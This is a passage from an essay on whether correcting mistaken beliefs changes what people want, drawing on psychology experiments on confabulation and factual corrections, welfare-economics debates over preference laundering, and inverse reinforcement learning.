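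But the friend has no grounds for calling the Sunday lunches pointless just because they began with a bad book, or for slipping cheese into Ruth's food on the assumption that she only wanted to be healthy. If Ruth accepts the facts, books a screening appointment and stays on the diet, her choice isn't evidence that she misunderstands them.

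## What if the reason a person gives is not the cause of the preference?

People often don't know why they prefer something, although the example of Ruth's diet assumed that she does. Suppose a patient with a cold says he wants an antibiotic because antibiotics kill the virus. He believes this, but he would have asked for the drug anyway, because his mother always gave him pills when he was ill and he feels looked after when a doctor prescribes something. His answer is a *confabulation*, a reason that someone sincerely gives for a choice but that did not cause it. If the doctor explains that antibiotics don't kill viruses, the patient may accept this and still want the drug.

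The doctor has corrected a real mistake, but the request never depended on it. Williams held that a desire gives no reason to act if it depends on a false belief. Since this desire does not, the doctor has no grounds for treating the request as withdrawn. Asking "Would you still want this if the belief were false?" may not help, because the patient's answer will rest on the same mistaken view of his motives. The man who says he cycles to work for speed may predict that his wish to cycle would fall from 8 to 3 if the bus were faster, and then find that it falls only to 7.

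### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. Interviewers asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

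In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

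Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. For example, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same thing.

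A patient who tells his doctor he wants a drug "because it kills the virus" may be telling the truth. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and a belief that a drug works is a very plausible cause of wanting it. But he would probably give the same reason even if that belief were not the cause, so the doctor may learn little from his answer that she could not have guessed.

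The experiments also have weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. People may know more about why they chose a career than about why they chose one of several identical pairs of stockings. Perhaps the last pair looked better to shoppers who had already seen three others. A shopper who praised the knit would then be right about the last step in the process and unaware only of what came before it. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot observe, and that some of their statistical tests were inappropriate.

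### Swapped photographs

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the design. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women, picked the more attractive face from each, and then explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to show them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials. In the others, many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, these explanations did not differ significantly from genuine ones in features such as how specific, emotional or certain they were.

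Johansson and Hall called this *choice blindness* and then looked for it in opinions that people care about more. In a 2012 experiment, they and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a survey on moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Before a Swedish general election, the researchers altered voters' answers to a political survey to place them in the opposing camp. Voters detected no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered overall score as their own.

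Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many participants in such experiments notice the swap and keep quiet. They asked 41 people to choose between pairs of photographs and, in eight trials each, showed them the picture they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants objected in 56.4% of these trials. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. With these answers included, participants identified 92.1% of the swaps. They rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped, so they were not just guessing. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had rejected.

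Someone who knowingly makes up a reason to be polite to an experimenter is not confabulating, because the reason is not sincere. But politeness may not explain all of the 2005 result. A card trick gives people better grounds to doubt their own memory than a computer does, and some of Grassi's participants may have worked out which pairs were swaps only when they saw the sheet. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a helper, since a reason invented out of politeness is no better a guide to what someone wants than a confabulated one.

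Grassi and colleagues also mention experiments in which a swap changed what people preferred afterwards. If people come to like what they have just defended, an invented reason may support a preference it did not cause, and refuting that reason could then change the preference.

### Running out of reasons

Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2000) studied people who run out of reasons instead of making them up. They interviewed 30 students about a story in which a brother and sister sleep together once on holiday. The two use contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students condemned them. When a student mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that neither happens in the story. Many students then dropped the reason but still condemned the siblings. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that people usually judge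 by intuition and look for reasons later.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) replied that many people do not believe the story. In their experiments, participants tended to doubt that the affair would be harmless. Few accepted that it was harmless, had no other reason to object, and still condemned it. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings usually ends badly has a reason to condemn it, even if the interviewer stipulates that no harm was done.

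The same could be true of a patient who keeps asking for an antibiotic after the doctor explains that it won't work on a virus. Before concluding that he never wanted it for the virus, the doctor should find out whether he believed her.

### When only the belief changes

A doctor cannot observe what caused a patient's request, but researchers can change the beliefs of randomly chosen people and see whether their preferences also change. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues did this with 1,759 American parents in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014). Some parents read an official text on the lack of evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, while a control group read about feeding birds. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed people a fact-check of Donald Trump's claims about crime during the 2016 election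 campaign. Coppock, Gross and colleagues tested fact-checks of 21 widely shared falsehoods on 17,681 people during the 2020 campaign in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2023).

*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years on Americans' tendency to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. The belief change in the table comes from one of these experiments, which Sides described in Good Authority.

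| Correction | Change in belief | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and autism, for the third of parents least favourable to vaccines (Nyhan and colleagues) | Strong agreement that some vaccines cause autism fell from 8.9% to 5.1% | The share "very likely" to vaccinate a future child fell from 70% to 45% |
| Crime, for Trump supporters (Nyhan and colleagues) | Belief that crime had risen fell from 4.17 to 3.31 on a five-point scale | Favourability towards Trump fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, which was not significant |
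| Falsehoods in the 2020 campaign (Coppock and colleagues) | False beliefs fell by 10.5 points out of 100 | Feelings towards the people and groups involved changed by less than 0.25 points out of 100 |
| Number of immigrants (Hopkins and colleagues) | Estimates fell by 11 percentage points after an explicit correction | No consistent change in attitudes to immigration |

The vaccine result is the most alarming, because the correction worked but the preference moved the wrong way. Nyhan and colleagues suspect that these parents thought of other objections to defend their dislike of vaccines. But the parents were only saying what they would do for a hypothetical child, and the correction slightly raised the other parents' intention to vaccinate, though not significantly. Coppock and colleagues cite a ten-country study of corrections about COVID-19 that found no effect on attitudes to vaccines.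 A helper should probably expect no change more often than a backlash.

Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, found the same separation between belief and support. They corrected four of Trump's false statements, including one that vaccines cause autism. His Republican supporters believed the statements much less afterwards, but did not change how they meant to vote or how they felt about him. The supporters who revised their beliefs most were not the ones who cooled towards him most.

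This doesn't necessarily mean that Trump's supporters were confused about their own motives. None of these researchers asked people why they supported Trump and then refuted the answer. *Does truth matter to voters?* reports Swire and colleagues' suggestion that some of the statements had little to do with what supporters cared about. Someone who backs a candidate because of taxes has no reason to switch when they learn that crime has fallen. The experiments show that correcting a belief that merely accompanies a preference won't necessarily change the preference, but they are weaker evidence that people misreport their reasons.

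The immigration experiments also raise the possibility that a preference causes the belief given as its reason. People who think there are more immigrants tend to be more hostile to immigration, and Hopkins and colleagues suggest that they may guess high because they are hostile. Nisbett and Wilson had found a similar reversal when they showed students an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the cold version disliked the accent more, evidently because they disliked the man, but they insisted that the accent had made them dislike him.

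### When the preference changes too

Correcting other beliefs about immigrants has changed attitudes more than correcting beliefs about how many there are. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) describes an experiment that gave half the participants the correct figures for five statistics, including immigrants' unemployment and imprisonment rates. These participants became more supportive of legal immigrants. But correcting a more relevant belief does not always work. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave, 2026) reports that correcting Americans' beliefs about how much welfare Mexican immigrants use again had little effect on attitudes. Its subtitle mentions "shifting goalposts", presumably meaning that people who lose one objection turn to another.

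Correcting a belief can change what people do when the belief is clearly about how to get something they want. Robert Jensen (2010) found that boys in the Dominican Republic greatly underestimated how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school. He gave the real figures to boys at randomly chosen schools, and over the next four years they completed on average 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school than boys at other schools. Higher pay is a large part of why most people stay at school, whereas the crime rate is one of many things that affect how people vote.

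Arguments can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, although many psychologists have thought that believers' reasons are mostly rationalisations. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and their reasons for believing it, to an AI model that then argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the experiment with 2,193 people and varied what the AI did.

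In the first of the two new studies, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. When the researchers instructed the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, belief fell by a similar 11.6 points. When they instructed it to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8. In the second study, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. A single written message lowered it by 11.8. The AI also affected people who considered the theory very important to their worldview, and those whose friends and family mostly shared it.

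These results count against the idea that the reasons people give play no part in sustaining their beliefs, because answering those reasons with facts worked much better than rapport and storytelling. Still, of the participants who had leaned towards believing their theory, only 16.5% in the first study and 23.1% in the second thought it more likely false than true after the standard conversation. The new experiments also measured beliefs rather than behaviour. In 2024, participants said they were more willing to argue with other believers, but that was only a stated intention, so it remains unclear how much these conversations change what people do.

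### Correct the belief and ask again

The safest course is to correct the belief, ask what the person wants now, and act on the answer. Suppose ten patients say they want an antibiotic to kill a cold virus, and seven would drop the request once they understood that antibiotics don't kill viruses. A doctor who assumes from the stated reason that all ten would drop it will be wrong about three. She can find out which three by taking a minute to explain and then ask.

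The doctor has to ask in a way that lets the patient disagree. "Do you still want it?" is better than "So you won't be needing it, then." The swapped photographs also show why it is risky to serve someone's aim without telling them and rely on them to object. Grassi's participants did not object to wrong pictures because they thought the pictures were part of the experiment. A patient may go home with a cough syrup he did not want because he assumes the doctor has her reasons, and he may even explain to his wife why it is the better choice.

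If the person still makes the request after the correction, a helper can ask what else they hope to get from it. The answer may be another belief that the helper can check. In the 2014 vaccine experiment, the text about autism did not significantly reduce parents' worries about side effects in general, so a doctor who had discussed only autism would have left those worries unaddressed. But a helper should not treat each refuted reason as progress toward making the person give in. People who run out of reasons may still have the preference, and being unable to explain why one likes something is not a factual mistake. A doctor can still refuse to prescribe a useless antibiotic because overuse breeds resistant bacteria. She should give that as her reason rather than tell the patient that he doesn't really want the drug.

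Timing also matters because the effects of corrections fade. Coppock and colleagues still found about two-thirds of the effect on beliefs after a week, and half after more than two weeks. A parent who accepts in June that a vaccine is safe may need to hear the evidence again in November if the child is due to have it then.

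## How do economists correct mistaken choices, and does the method hold up?

Economists who judge a tax, a subsidy or a safety rule can't correct the beliefs of the millions of people it affects and then ask them again, as a doctor can with a patient, so they usually look at what those people choose. In an example by the economist Douglas Bernheim, a policy will lead Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Standard welfare economics treats whether this is good for her as a question of fact rather than opinion. If she would choose the salad over the sandwich, she is better off with it.

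Judging welfare by people's choices assumes that people are the best judges of their own well-being and try to benefit themselves when they choose. This can give the wrong answer when they misunderstand their options. If patients choose antibiotics in the false belief that they cure colds, a policy that made antibiotics easier to get would count as a benefit to them. To avoid such results without imposing their own tastes, many economists correct the preferences that people's choices reveal before using them to judge welfare. This is called *preference laundering* or *preference purification*.

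### Mistakes and malice

The economist John Harsanyi gave the idea its classic form in a 1977 essay, "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour". A person's *manifest* preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their *true* preferences are the ones they would have if they reasoned carefully, in a suitable state of mind, and "had all the relevant factual information" (quoted in Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought society should satisfy true preferences, not manifest ones. His standard is about as demanding as the full-information accounts that Connie Rosati criticised.

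Harsanyi also wanted to leave out antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice, even when the people who hold them are fully informed. Robert Goodin's 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences" is mainly about excluding preferences of this kind rather than correcting mistaken ones. Goodin argued that we count people's preferences out of respect for people, and that this respect gives us no reason to count a wish to degrade them.

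The two kinds of laundering can remove the same preference for different reasons. The woman who wrongly blames her neighbour for poisoning her dog may lose her wish for revenge when she learns that he is innocent. But if she enjoys seeing him suffer, no fact about the dog will change her wish, and an economist who ignores it is judging what is worth wanting. That judgement may well be right, but it doesn't correct a factual belief, so a defence of one kind of laundering doesn't automatically cover the other.

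### Keeping the choices people understood

Economists reason in a circle if they define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with someone's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed avoiding this by asking whether the person understood the options.

In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She must choose between a closed red box of apples and a closed yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but misremembers the pears as bananas, so she takes the yellow box. Bernheim calls her ranking of the fruits a *direct* judgement and her ranking of the boxes an *indirect* one, which is close to the distinction between intrinsic and instrumental preferences. Behavioural economists have found many faults in people's indirect judgements,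 but Bernheim thinks they have found none in direct ones. An economist who says that Norma likes apples too much is only disagreeing with her about what makes a good life.

The method has three steps:

1. Collect the person's choices, and separate what she chooses from the circumstances in which she chooses it, such as the time of day or the order of the menu.
2. Discard any choice she made while misperceiving her options, for instance because she wasn't paying attention, remembered wrongly or misjudged the consequences.
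3. Rank the options by the choices that are left. One option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If the remaining choices conflict, leave the two options unranked.

Norma takes the yellow box when both boxes are closed but would take the red one if they were open. Without step 2, these choices conflict and the method can't rank the boxes. Once the economist discards the closed-box choice, which Norma made from memory, the method ranks the red box higher.

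The evidence for step 2 can come from outside the choices. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks one option when he hears both described aloud and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark or that he is blind, only the first choice should count. Often a short test of what the person knows would provide enough evidence.

Step 3 can yield a range instead of a single value. Suppose someone values an object at $3 in one setting and $5 in another, and understands it equally well in both. Then the method shows only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to them.

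Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made in a situation discarded from the analysis and that contradicts the person's other choices. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right. By this definition, a patient who overrates a drug but would still take it after learning the truth has not made a mistake.

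Bernheim later defined the relevant misunderstanding as one that conflicts with the information *available* to the person. This definition covers Norma, who has looked in the boxes, and the tourist, who knows which side the British drive on. Read strictly, it does not cover the man in Williams's example if the petrol is in a bottle labelled gin, because he has no information that it is petrol. But it would be absurd to treat his choice as evidence that petrol is good for him. Bernheim's general premise handles this case better, because it has economists defer only to direct judgements and to *correctly informed* indirect ones.

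The method also limits what paternalists can claim. Suppose Norman never orders salad, and an economist says that he prefers it but orders other dishes out of habit. If there is no setting in which Norman would choose the salad, Bernheim won't accept that he would be better off with it. An economist who wants to overrule some of Norman's choices has to find others, made with a better understanding, that contradict them.

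### Painkillers and light bulbs

Researchers can rarely tell every shopper what a product contains, so Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2014), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, compared ordinary shoppers with pharmacists, who already know. Shops often sell their own version of a well-known headache pill, at about a third of the national brand's price according to NBER's *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014). Bronnenberg and colleagues found that the average consumer chose the national brand 26% of the time, while pharmacists chose it only 9% of the time. If pharmacists differed from other shoppers only in what they know, a lack of knowledge would explain about two-thirds of the average consumer's choices of the national brand (17 of the 26 percentage points).

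Chefs similarly bought fewer national brands of staples such as salt and sugar. These brands' share of their purchases was 12 percentage points lower than for otherwise similar people. When Bronnenberg and colleagues extended the analysis to 50 health categories and 241 food and drink categories, mistakes explained a sizeable part of the extra people pay for branded health products, but much less of it for most food and drink. This is roughly what one would expect, since it is harder for people to tell what is in a pill than to judge a biscuit by its taste.

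Bernheim and Rangel suggest using such stand-ins for people whose own choices are nearly all suspect, provided the stand-ins are otherwise similar. But pharmacists may differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge. They might trust shop brands more because they deal with the suppliers, or get less comfort from a familiar packet. That comfort can matter. In 1981, Alan Branthwaite and Peter Cooper reported a trial with 835 women who took painkillers for headaches. Aspirin in a well-known brand's packaging relieved their pain better than the same aspirin in plain packaging. A shopper who thinks the brand works better may therefore be partly right because she thinks so, and learning what pharmacists know could reduce her relief.

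Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky (2015) avoided the need for stand-ins by having the same people choose twice. They gave a national sample of Americans $10 each to shop online for either incandescent light bulbs or compact fluorescent ones, which use far less electricity, at a range of prices. Some participants then learned how much each kind of bulb would cost to run, and everyone chose again. The information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulbs by about $2.30 on average, and the bulbs' market share at ordinary prices by about 12 percentage points. When they gave similar information to customers in hardware stores, it made no detectable difference to what the customers bought.

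The change in what someone will pay once they know the facts measures their mistake in dollars, which helps to compare policies. Suppose fluorescent bulbs cost $2 more than incandescent ones. Ann would pay $1 extra for them, but would pay $5 extra if she knew the running costs. Ben knows the running costs and dislikes the light so much that he would have to be paid $6 to accept fluorescent bulbs at the same price.

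| Policy | Ann | Ben | Total, counting the cost of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Buys incandescent | Buys incandescent | $0 |
| Subsidise fluorescent bulbs by $2 | Buys fluorescent, a gain of 5 − 2 = $3 | Still buys incandescent | $3 |
| Ban incandescent bulbs | Buys fluorescent, a gain of $3 | Has to buy fluorescent, a loss of 6 + 2 = $8 | −$5 |

Ann would also gain the $3 if she took in the information, but the store experiment suggests that she might not. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that a moderate subsidy may make people better off, but that ignorance and inattention do not by themselves justify banning incandescent bulbs, because many people still want them after learning what they cost. All this assumes that the second choice is better informed than the first. If the information merely made people feel that they ought to buy the greener bulb, the $2.30 measures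 persuasion rather than the correction of a mistake.

### A rational agent inside the person?

The best-known attack on preference laundering concerns people who know all the relevant facts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and asked at which prices they would sell it. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The time of day when they chose seems irrelevant to what they would eat a week later. But nobody was misinformed about the mugs or snacks, and the inconsistency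 doesn't show which choice was wrong.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised nudges, say that people make bad decisions which they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues ask what someone with all of these would choose. They imagine Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that knowledge doesn't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more to him, he can take whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does, without making any error of reasoning.

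So perfect reasoning may not lead to a single stable preference. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who assume it does treat each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a "psychological shell". The researchers know of no psychological theory that explains how this inner agent would arrive at its preferences.

One of their examples involves something that looks like a false belief but isn't. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet the same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory does not allow this combination. To see why, write $u$ for the utility of each prize in millions of dollars, and set the utility of nothing at zero. The first preference means that

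$$u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5) + 0.89\,u(0.5)$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(0.5)$ from both sides gives $0.11\,u(0.5) > 0.10\,u(2.5)$, which is the opposite of the second preference.

A leading explanation is that the difference between 99% and certainty feels bigger than the difference between 10% and 11%. Some decision theorists have proposed correcting for this when a doctor must use an unconscious patient's earlier survey answers to choose for him. In effect, they replace the weights the patient seems to give the probabilities with the probabilities themselves. But the patient knew the probabilities, because the survey stated them. If someone had asked him how likely a 1% outcome was, he would presumably have said 1%. He chose *as if* he had a false belief, but he had no false belief to correct.

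### Hausman's defence and what followed

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had endorsed purified preferences as evidence about welfare, though not as what welfare consists of. He replied that we can tell what Joe prefers without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets do, and his preference for cake is a mistake.

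Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *‘On the Econ within’* by describing Joe more fully. He cares about his health and also about small pleasures, and he thinks there is a time to keep resolutions and a time to be spontaneous. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money to buy cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman has to assume that Joe weighs things correctly at the mirror and incorrectly at the counter. Asking Joe which is his true self may not help, since his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

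The reply is convincing for this version of Joe. Real people are often less evenly balanced. Someone who regrets every binge, wherever he thinks about it, gives Hausman much better evidence.

Purified preferences could also be defined without an inner process, as the preferences Joe would have if all his attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to his present ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and intends to choose the cake. He could become consistent by giving up either the cake or the aim of staying healthy. Choosing between these changes requires something besides consistency, such as general evidence that health is good for people.

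Requiring consistency also doesn't rule out false beliefs. Williams's petrol drinker, for instance, is entirely consistent. A definition of purified preferences must therefore separately require that the relevant beliefs be true.

Fumagalli defends a theory with both requirements. It identifies welfare with the satisfaction of *informed* preferences, which people can form from accurate information and considered judgement. It is less demanding than Harsanyi's theory because it doesn't require the *ideal* preferences of someone with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli argues that such a theory doesn't need to assume an inner agent, because its requirements concern the information behind a preference and its consistency with other preferences, not the mental process that produced it. If some inconsistency remains, economists can often still give a range, as Bernheim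 and Rangel do.

This answers the objection that laundering depends on bad psychology, but it gives up much of what Harsanyi and the advocates of nudges wanted. A range of $3.12 to $7.12 for a mug avoids false precision, but it doesn't settle whether someone should buy one for $5, and a similar range wouldn't settle where a cafeteria manager should put the cake.

### How much of this applies to factual errors?

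Infante and colleagues exempt some mistakes from their critique. Energy companies often sell exactly the same electricity under different tariffs, and many customers fail to choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that economists can reasonably call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price whatever the customer thinks of them, whereas no similar ranking exists for cake and fruit.

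The antibiotic is more like the tariff. Whether it shortens a cold doesn't depend on how the patient sees it, and if it has no effect on the cold, how he weighs health against side effects hardly matters. Suppose being well by Friday is worth 100 to him when he is coughing at night but 40 when he feels better in the morning, and avoiding side effects is worth 5 at both times. A useless drug is then worth −5 to him both at night and in the morning.

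But suppose the drug raised his chance of recovery by ten percentage points. At night it would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, and in the morning 0.1 × 40 − 5 = −1. Even if he knew the facts, he would want the drug at night but not in the morning. Correcting his belief about the size of the benefit doesn't tell the doctor which weighing to act on. The critique is therefore weak against correcting a belief when, given the facts, the same option is better on any plausible weighing. It is stronger when someone uses the corrected belief to predict a choice between things that the person weighs differently at different times.

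Some choices that vary with context also involve factual errors. Abrahamson (2023), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that whether economists may correct a context-dependent choice depends on what in the person's decision-making produced it. If Joe takes the cake because the display hides the fruit and he thinks there is none, he has misperceived his options, and the manager can just tell him about the fruit. If he sees both and the display merely sways him toward the cake, he has no false belief to correct.

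### When nobody knows who is wrong

Laundering a mistaken choice requires the economist to know the facts. When people disagree about the facts and nobody can settle the matter, economists often fall back on the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, it is better for society. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) showed what can go wrong with an example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. So each expects

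$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10$$

from the duel and prefers it to not fighting. But they cannot both have an 85% chance of winning. Whoever wins, the two outcomes add up to 1 − 5 = −4. If the men are evenly matched, the duel is worth −2 to each of them. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore proposed applying the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities.

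Philippe Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for cases in which people agree on what to do but not on why. Suppose two shopkeepers support a new road. One wants more passing traffic and expects the road to bring it, while the other wants less and expects the road to reduce it. Their agreement is poor evidence that the road would be good for both, because at least one of them must be wrong about the traffic. But different reasons can be compatible. If one shopkeeper wants the road because it is safer and the other because it is quieter, both may be right.

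Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong (2014) developed a test that doesn't require anyone to decide who is right. They illustrate it with two economists, Joe and Bob, who bet on whether a pillow contains natural or artificial filling. They have to cut the pillow open to find out. Suppose the loser pays the winner $100, and the winner spends $50 of that on a new pillow. Joe is 90% sure the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure it is artificial, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35.

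| | Joe | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each expects | +$35 | +$35 | +$70 |
| If the filling is natural | +$50 | −$100 | −$50 |
| If the filling is artificial | −$100 | +$50 | −$50 |

The *belief-neutral* test checks whether an arrangement is efficient under Joe's beliefs, under Bob's, and under every weighted average of the two. An arrangement is inefficient if some alternative would make both men better off. The bet is inefficient under all of these beliefs because it always destroys a $50 pillow. Suppose Joe's belief is accurate. The bet is then worth $35 to Joe and −$85 to Bob, so if Bob paid Joe $60 to call it off, both would be better off.

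Some deals between people who disagree pass the test. A farmer and an insurer may have different views of how likely hail is, but if the farmer badly needs protection against a ruined crop, insurance can make both better off, whoever is closer to the truth. The test also leaves out the fun of betting unless the economist adds it to the payoffs. For example, if settling the argument is worth more than $50 to Joe and Bob together, adding that value means cutting open the pillow is no longer a waste.

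An onlooker can therefore know that the bet will leave the pair poorer without knowing which of them is mistaken. She has little to correct, because she can't tell them what is in the pillow, and they already know that they disagree and what a pillow costs. She could still suggest a cheaper way to find out, such as reading the label. If they still want to cut the pillow open, the test gives her grounds for calling the bet wasteful, but it doesn't settle whether she may stop two adults from making it.

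Treating all beliefs neutrally makes less sense when the evidence has settled who is right. The patient with a cold thinks an antibiotic will raise his chance of recovery by 0.4, and the doctor thinks it will do nothing. If someone gives the patient's belief a weight of $w$ and the doctor's a weight of $1-w$, taking the drug is worth

$$100 \times 0.4w - 5$$

more than not taking it. This is positive whenever $w$ is greater than one-eighth. Under the belief-neutral test, the drug is therefore worth taking on some averages of the two beliefs and not on others, and the test gives no verdict. To conclude that the patient is better off without it, the doctor has to say that he is wrong about the drug.

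## Can a machine tell what a person believes from what the person wants?

A doctor has to know what a patient believes about a drug before she can say he is wrong, and she can ask him. Many AI systems have to infer people's beliefs from what they do, such as which routes they drive or which videos they watch. But every choice depends on both what a person believes and what they want, and very different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice.

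Suppose Carla and Dev each turn down a sure thing worth 8 to them and gamble on a prize instead. Carla thinks her chance of winning is 0.9 and values the prize at 10. Dev thinks his chance is 0.5 and values the prize at 18. The gamble is worth the same to both:

$$0.9 \times 10 = 0.5 \times 18 = 9$$

Offering them other sure things doesn't tell them apart, because each would swap the gamble for anything worth more than 9 and nothing worth less. But if the true chance is 0.5, only Carla is making a mistake. If she knew the odds, the gamble would be worth 5 to her and she would take the sure thing, while Dev would go on gambling. A machine that sees only their choices cannot tell which one has a false belief.

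### Betting on a recovery

Economists have long tried to separate beliefs from wants by looking at bets. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry must think rain more likely, since the prize is the same. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out that this inference works only if the prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens.

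One of its examples is a woman whose husband is ill. Suppose she is indifferent between winning $100 if he recovers and winning $100 if he does not. On Savage's assumption that money is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks he has an even chance of recovering. But if money would be worth twice as much to her with him to share it, she must think his chance is one in three, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

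*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states the problem in general terms. Let $\mu$ be the probability she gives to his recovery, and let $u_1$ and $u_0$ be her utility for money if he recovers and if he does not. A bet that pays $x$ in the first case and $y$ in the second is worth

$$\mu\,u_1(x) + (1-\mu)\,u_0(y)$$

Replacing $\mu$ with any other probability $\tilde\mu$ between 0 and 1 leaves the total unchanged if we also multiply $u_1$ by $\mu/\tilde\mu$ and $u_0$ by $(1-\mu)/(1-\tilde\mu)$, so her bets are compatible with every belief she might have. One of these pairs of utilities may make money equally valuable in both cases, but we cannot tell from her choices that it is the true pair.

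AI researchers face the same difficulty when they use inverse reinforcement learning to infer goals from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes what is probably the method's largest application so far. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how drivers trade off traffic, distance, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Drivers presumably know their usual roads fairly well, so false beliefs may not distort these estimates much. But even an observer who knows exactly what a person expects from each action cannot fully work out what the person wants. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a family of different rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

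### The closed noodle shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, developed a method that allows for false beliefs. They start with a simulated person walking around a small grid of streets to find lunch:

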